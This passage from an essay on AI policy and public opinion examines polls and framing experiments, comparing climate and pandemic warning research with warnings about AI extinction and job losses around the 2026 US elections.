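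Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well. However, a group can build a good record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, particularly when one party wins so widely.

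This is compatible with the CNN poll, in which nearly two-thirds of voters called AI and data centres extremely or very important to their vote, because an issue can matter to voters without affecting whom they choose if they see no difference between the candidates. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. A voter in that last group who is terrified of AI has no obvious way to express that fear when voting. Ballot measures and local races, where Transformer did see an effect, often offer a clearer choice.

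### Whether extinction warnings leave the public unmoved

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise people. If that means people refuse to think about the subject, the events of September 2026 are evidence against it. Coxon's post reached more people than almost any campaign could pay to reach, and most adults polled said they were concerned about human survival.

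At least some of that concern predates the warnings. In a 2023 poll, 76 per cent of American voters believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The wording differs from Quinnipiac's, so the two figures can't show a trend, but they make it hard to argue that the public was indifferent before Coxon spoke. They also suggest that campaigners have been overestimating how much they still need to persuade people of the danger.

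The argument is stronger as a claim about mobilising voters. Nobody has shown that September's warnings got people to vote, changed whom they chose or led them to write to a legislator, and the campaign that followed was about jobs, bills and children. But an extinction warning can influence policy without mobilising voters. Amodei published his call for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, and Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. A warning that persuades a few hundred legislators, executives and donors could lead to a law while barely changing the results of a national poll. Finding out whether September's warnings persuaded such people would require interviewing them, since a survey of 2,000 adults would include hardly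 any.

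## How far the climate and pandemic results apply to AI

Researchers have run more experiments on warnings about climate change and COVID-19 than on warnings about AI. Those results are useful to AI campaigners to the extent that the cases are similar. The table compares twelve of the main results.

| Study | Threat | Contrast tested | Messenger or format | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
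| Feinberg and Willer | Climate | Dire or hopeful ending | News article | Scepticism | Up after the dire ending among people with a strong belief in a just world |
| Rodon and colleagues | Climate | Warming of 1.5°C up to 4°C | Graph and short text | Support for state funding and taxes | About level |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Climate | Doom-and-gloom text or unrelated text | Illustrated text | Policy support | No clear change on average |
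| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Climate | Distance-reducing exercise or unrelated text | Text and writing task | Policy support | Up slightly |
| Bernauer and McGrath | Climate | Health, economy or community as the reason for a policy, or climate risk | Short text | Policy support | No significant difference |
| Dorison and colleagues | COVID-19 | Losses or gains | Advice adapted from the World Health Organization | Anxiety; support for government action | Anxiety up 0.25 standard deviations; support up 0.03 |
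| Flores and colleagues | COVID-19 | Same plan, different sponsor | Politicians or experts | Support for the plan | About 0.2 standard deviations lower from the other side's politicians |
| Hayashi and colleagues | A future pandemic | Bad news about infections or a control group | Television-style graphic | Strictness of restrictions | Stricter, but not two weeks later |
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI | Extinction headlines or none | News headlines | Perceived immediate harms | No clear fall |
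| Roniger | AI | Article on catastrophe or none | Article | Support for a federal agency | Up |
| Battiston and colleagues | AI | Warning about jobs or none | Invented politician | Support for political intervention | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Menon and Zhang | AI | Job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Experts' forecast | Support for retraining and other responses | No difference |

The AI messages seem to have raised policy support more than the climate messages did, but they were also tested against an easier comparison. Roniger and Battiston compared a warning with no message, whereas Rodon's team compared one climate forecast with another, and Bernauer and McGrath compared one argument for climate policy with another.

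The doom-and-gloom climate text and Roniger's articles on AI catastrophe are the most closely matched materials. Their results might differ because AI is newer, less partisan and less familiar as a danger, because AI rules burden the public less, or because support for those rules started higher or lower, which affects how much it could rise.

### Opinions that have had less time to settle

Bernauer and McGrath thought their messages had little effect because Americans had already heard years of argument about climate policy. In *Framing Theory* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman explain why that should matter. They model a person's attitude toward a proposal as the sum of their ratings of it on each consideration that comes to mind, weighted by how much each consideration matters to them. New information can change the ratings, while framing changes the weights.

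For example, suppose three people are judging a licensing agency for AI. All three rate it +3 for preventing catastrophe and at first give that the same weight as one other consideration. Then they read a warning about catastrophe.

| | Other consideration | Attitude before | Weight on catastrophe after the warning | Attitude after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent, priorities unsettled | Slows medical research (−3) | 0 | 0.70 | +1.2 |
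| Ambivalent, priorities settled | Slows medical research (−3) | 0 | 0.52 | +0.12 |
| Already in favour | Restrains companies (+2) | +2.5 | 0.70 | +2.7 |

The warning has a large effect only on the first person. The second has thought about the issue for years and barely changes the weight they give each consideration. The third does change the weights, but both considerations already favour the agency, so their support changes little.

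A weak opinion is different from ignorance, though. Chong and Druckman note that a frame works on considerations people can already call to mind, so better-informed people may respond more once researchers account for the strength of their prior opinions. People already understand what losing a job means, but someone who has never thought about how an AI system could escape human control has nothing for a short message to bring to mind. Unsettled opinions should therefore increase the effect of a brief warning about jobs more than that of a brief warning about loss of control, which has to explain the danger first. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, newcomers to the subject did become more concerned, but they had listened to a long talk and discussion.

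Many Americans seem ambivalent about AI. In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21 per cent must have agreed with both.

Opinions may have hardened since then. Earlier news weakens the effect of a new message only if people noticed the news, changed their minds because of it and still hold the new view. Millions of people noticed the extinction warnings of September 2026, but nobody has shown that the warnings changed their minds or that any change lasted. If both happened, an experiment like Roniger's would probably find a smaller effect today, because the warnings would already have persuaded some of the control group.

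On balance, framing should have more effect on opinion about AI than about climate change, because people's views on AI are less settled. This should also help opponents of regulation. In Battiston's experiment, an optimistic statement about AI lowered demand for political intervention, and a company with a large advertising budget could repeat such a statement far more often than an experimenter can.

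### Whether AI is following climate change into party politics

American opinion on climate change divides along party lines, and the doom-and-gloom text lowered policy support among conservatives. Worry about AI has begun to divide liberals and conservatives too. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives. Even if each poll had included only 200 liberals, the margin of error on their 19-point rise would be about 10 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

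Three other polls suggest that much of the gap between the parties opened recently:

- in October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that Democrats were 2 points more likely than Republicans to call AI very or extremely risky for society;
- in June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 61 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 9 points;
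- in September 2026, YouGov found a gap of 24 points in the share calling AI's risks very serious, with independents, at 45 per cent, closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

The questions behind these figures were worded differently, so some or all of the apparent increase could come from the wording. Part of the gap may also reflect views of technology in general. When YouGov asked about the danger that any technology would end the human race, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned.

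The kind of harm may also matter. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and tools online, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, but that conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. A warning about biased algorithms might therefore divide people more than a warning about jobs, even though both use immediate-harm framing.

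Democrats and Republicans still mostly agree on AI policy. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, and 72 per cent of each party supported safety testing before release. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI (72 to 61 per cent) and national-security testing (65 to 56 per cent). The parties may disagree more about stricter measures, as Harris and Trump voters did when *Politico*'s September poll asked about a pause.

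The partisan gap in worry may exist partly because a Republican president has dismissed the danger. Worry about AI may shift with the party in power, as confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI did. If so, the gap should narrow or reverse under a Democratic president. A gap caused by deeper ideological differences would last longer.

Evidence from other countries on whether politics predicts support for AI regulation is mixed. In the seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, left-right ideology did not predict support. But in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, support for legal requirements depended strongly on how people intended to vote. The seven-country study measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, not voting intention.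 People can follow their party on AI even if their views on those subjects don't affect their views on AI.

Worry about AI is therefore dividing along party lines, as worry about climate change did, but support for most AI policies has not yet done so. A catastrophic message should be less likely to reduce conservatives' support for AI safety standards than the climate text was to reduce their support for climate policy. This could change quickly if the parties take opposing positions on a bill. Conservatives' worry about AI has not risen since 2023, which also suggests that repeating the same extinction warnings may not win many of them over.

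### Little room to raise support

Ceiling effects are likely with AI rules, since 86 per cent of Americans already supported independent safety standards in September's Quinnipiac University Poll. Battiston's jobs statement raised support for political intervention from 64 to about 71 per cent, persuading nearly one in five of those who didn't already agree. If a message persuaded the same proportion of those who don't yet support safety standards, support would rise by only 2.6 points. Researchers would need about 2,600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, compared with about 770 to detect the effect of Battiston's statement.

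Worry about AI has more room to rise than support for standards. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 American adults, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. More than half of conservatives were still not concerned in 2026. An experiment could therefore find a clear effect on worry and none on support for standards simply because fewer people still needed persuading about standards.

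The AI Policy Institute tested whether support for AI rules changes with the wording of the question. In June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 per cent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation.

That range doesn't show the effect of wording alone, because the eight questions describe different policies. Two questions about formal review before release come closest to a simple rewording. When voters had to choose between a formal review, like the one for new drugs, and a lighter approach, 68 per cent chose the review. When pollsters asked about a formal review by itself, 65 per cent supported it. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference is not evidence that the wording mattered.

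The most popular option was also described in catastrophic terms, as safeguards to stop people using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Voters preferred it, by 78 to 8 per cent, to making users responsible for any illegal activity. The poll would be better evidence about framing if half the voters had instead read that the same option would protect jobs or children.

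Changing the alternative offered to respondents affected support much more than changing the wording. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban, but only 21 per cent chose it over mandatory standards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with safeguards, although the description of the ban stayed the same.

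Someone who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no rules, would give these same answers, so the answers don't show that voters are confused or easy to sway.

The strictness of the policy people choose may be a better outcome to measure than whether they approve of regulation. Since 78 per cent already prefer standards to nothing but only 21 per cent prefer a ban to standards, a message has much more room to raise the second figure. Catastrophic framing should be most likely to beat immediate-harm framing on strict measures, because a ban seems more proportionate to extinction than to unfair hiring. Roniger's results fit this, since the fearful article did best on a six-month pause but not on a federal agency.

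AI could also become much more salient to voters. Only 6 per cent of voters in Jain's poll ranked it among their top two issues. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without planning to base their own vote on it. Most of the climate and pandemic experiments measured whether people approved of a policy, so they are little help in judging whether a frightening message makes an issue matter more to people.

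### Rules that companies pay for first

Fuel taxes cost the public money, and lockdowns restrict people's freedom. If a rule requires safety tests for AI, the developer pays first, although customers might later face higher prices or wait longer for new products. People have less reason to reject a warning if accepting it doesn't commit them to a sacrifice. Messages about AI risk should therefore be more likely than climate or pandemic messages to raise support for policy, and less likely to backfire.

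Cost can't fully explain the weak climate results, though. Rodon and colleagues asked about state funding and about higher taxes to pay for it, and worse forecasts didn't raise support for either. People may also back AI rules so readily because nobody has asked them to pay. If so, that support would be less secure than it looks.

The seven-country study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to testing what people would give up for AI safety. It is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly combine several features of a proposal to measure how much each feature matters. Its 14,239 participants each judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

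- the purpose was to protect people's safety or to promote innovation;
- government authorities or technology firms would write the rules;
- the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. For example, one proposal might have governments write national rules to protect safety, while the other might have firms write international rules to promote innovation. Because the researchers combined the proposals' features at random, comparing how often people chose safety proposals with how often they chose innovation proposals shows how much the purpose mattered.

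People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, a gap about four times as large as that for either of the other features. This gap understates the preference for safety when people had to choose between the two, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 per cent of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60 per cent of the time.

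Participants' preference for safety was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. If the severity of a harm largely determined how much safety people wanted, we might expect a stronger preference in warfare. The similarity is a modest reason to doubt that a catastrophic message would always produce more support for safety rules than a message about work. But participants read about both the benefits and the risks of AI in each area, and none read about human extinction.

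Giving up some innovation is a sacrifice, and the people with the most to gain from innovation seemed less willing to make it. Among people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, the preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of these. Better knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be the reason, because people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly preferred safety about as strongly as others did. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the results need testing on a new sample.

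The evidence appears to conflict on whether people support AI rules because they distrust the companies and want to restrain them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation. In the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The seven-country analysis compared people who saw AI as equally risky. If distrust increases support for regulation by making AI seem riskier, the analysis would have removed that part of the effect. The study's question about support for regulation was also vague, and average agreement was 5.28 out of 7.

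Trust did seem to matter for who people thought should write the rules. People who trusted technology companies more had a weaker preference for government over company authority, though even they slightly preferred the government. Campaigners who appeal to distrust of the companies may therefore increase support for government oversight more than they persuade people that AI needs rules at all.

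None of the proposals would have cost participants any money. A study could easily test whether a cost changes support by asking half of a sample whether they support safety tests for AI, and the other half whether they support the same tests if AI services cost $5 more a month. Giving some people in each half a catastrophic or immediate-harm message would show whether either message makes people more willing to pay.

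### Harms that people have already experienced

In 2020, people could compare a message about COVID-19 with what was happening at their local hospital. Far fewer people have experienced serious harm from AI, and nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1 per cent considered it that risky for themselves. Many people who read a warning about their own jobs will therefore think the danger applies to others.

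Experience with a harm could strengthen or weaken the effect of a warning about it. People who have seen the harm find the warning easier to believe, but they learn less from it. This may be why loss wording made people more anxious during the pandemic without changing their views on policy much. People would learn more from a warning about an unfamiliar AI harm but find it harder to believe.

People who use AI are not necessarily less worried about it. In an earlier poll on possible causes of human extinction, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Using a chatbot is different from being harmed by one, and frequent users probably differ from other people in age and occupation. But the result is a reason for campaigners not to assume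 that people who know the technology will find extinction warnings absurd.

A campaign that chooses its audience by age could easily pick the wrong group, because whether younger or older people appear more worried about AI depends on the survey question. Eom and colleagues found that 57.4 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The pattern reversed when the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more concerned than excited about AI: 41 per cent of those aged 18 to 34 were more concerned, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Young people may see serious risks in AI and still be excited about it.

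Opinion can also change quickly once a danger becomes real. In a conversation published by The Argument, an American political magazine, Jain drew a comparison with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls showed that ending those protections was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the protections were gone. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, another participant, worried that it might take a crisis for voters to care more about AI.

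The magazine also reported that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This could mean people become more willing to accept strict rules when they can see jobs disappearing. But politicians have spent decades promising to protect manufacturing jobs, so voters may favour a ban there for reasons unrelated to AI.

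*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also predicts that opinions will change as people encounter AI's effects. It compares AI with nuclear power, where major events have strongly influenced what rules people want. If this is right, experiments from before the Hugging Face incident may underestimate how persuasive a catastrophic message can be now.

Job losses from AI could become familiar, as COVID-19 did, and people would then find warnings about them more believable but learn less from them. Because no one can live through human extinction, people will always have to judge warnings about it by reasoning from smaller events.

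### Which findings are likely to carry over

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that worry and policy support can change separately. It appeared in both the climate and pandemic experiments, even though people had settled opinions on climate change and were living through the pandemic. Brodeur's experiment on electricity use found a similar gap between beliefs about AI and support for rules.

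The effects of a single message on policy views will probably also fade, as they did in Hayashi's pandemic experiment and apparently in Battiston's AI experiment. They may fade faster for AI because opinions about it are less settled, so whatever people hear next can change their minds again.

The effect of political sponsors probably applies to AI too. Flores and colleagues found that people were less supportive of COVID-19 plans from the other side's politicians when the disease was less than a year old, so sponsors can matter even when an issue has no long partisan history. A bill that only one party's leaders promote could therefore lose support among the other party's voters, even though the parties currently agree on AI standards.

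Bleaker forecasts left support for climate policy unchanged in Spain, but this result is less certain to apply to AI. Opinions on AI are probably less settled than those on climate, the public pays less for the rules, and Roniger's articles raised support for an agency. However, if support for AI policy is already near the top of the scale, a study could still fail to detect a rise.

It is doubtful that the backfire among conservatives extends to AI, because it was small even for climate change and Republicans support most of the AI safety measures that pollsters have asked about. If it does occur with AI, it will probably affect support for a pause or another strict measure on which the parties already differ, so an experiment that measured only support for safety standards could miss it.

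Dorison's advice to prefer gain wording may not apply either. Many people don't know what losing control of AI would involve, so telling them only what they could gain from regulation might leave them wondering why it is needed.

Menon and Zhang's experiment on the date of job losses gives some support to the finding that making a danger feel closer has a weak effect. But it tested only closeness in time, and no comparable experiment has shown people an AI harm in their own town or workplace and then measured their support for a law.

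No one has tested whether the climate results on actions that take effort also hold for AI. Both the doom-and-gloom text and the distance exercise reduced tree planting, and an AI warning could likewise reduce the number of people who finish a long letter to a legislator. The effect of AI warnings on whether people actually sign a petition, which takes less effort, is also unknown.

Telling people that a remedy works also may not help as much with AI as it did with pandemic preparedness. Campaigners could point to safety testing in aviation or medicine, but their audience would have to believe that similar tests can detect dangerous behaviour in an AI system. Researchers could study this by giving all participants the same catastrophic warning and giving half of them evidence about AI safety tests as well.
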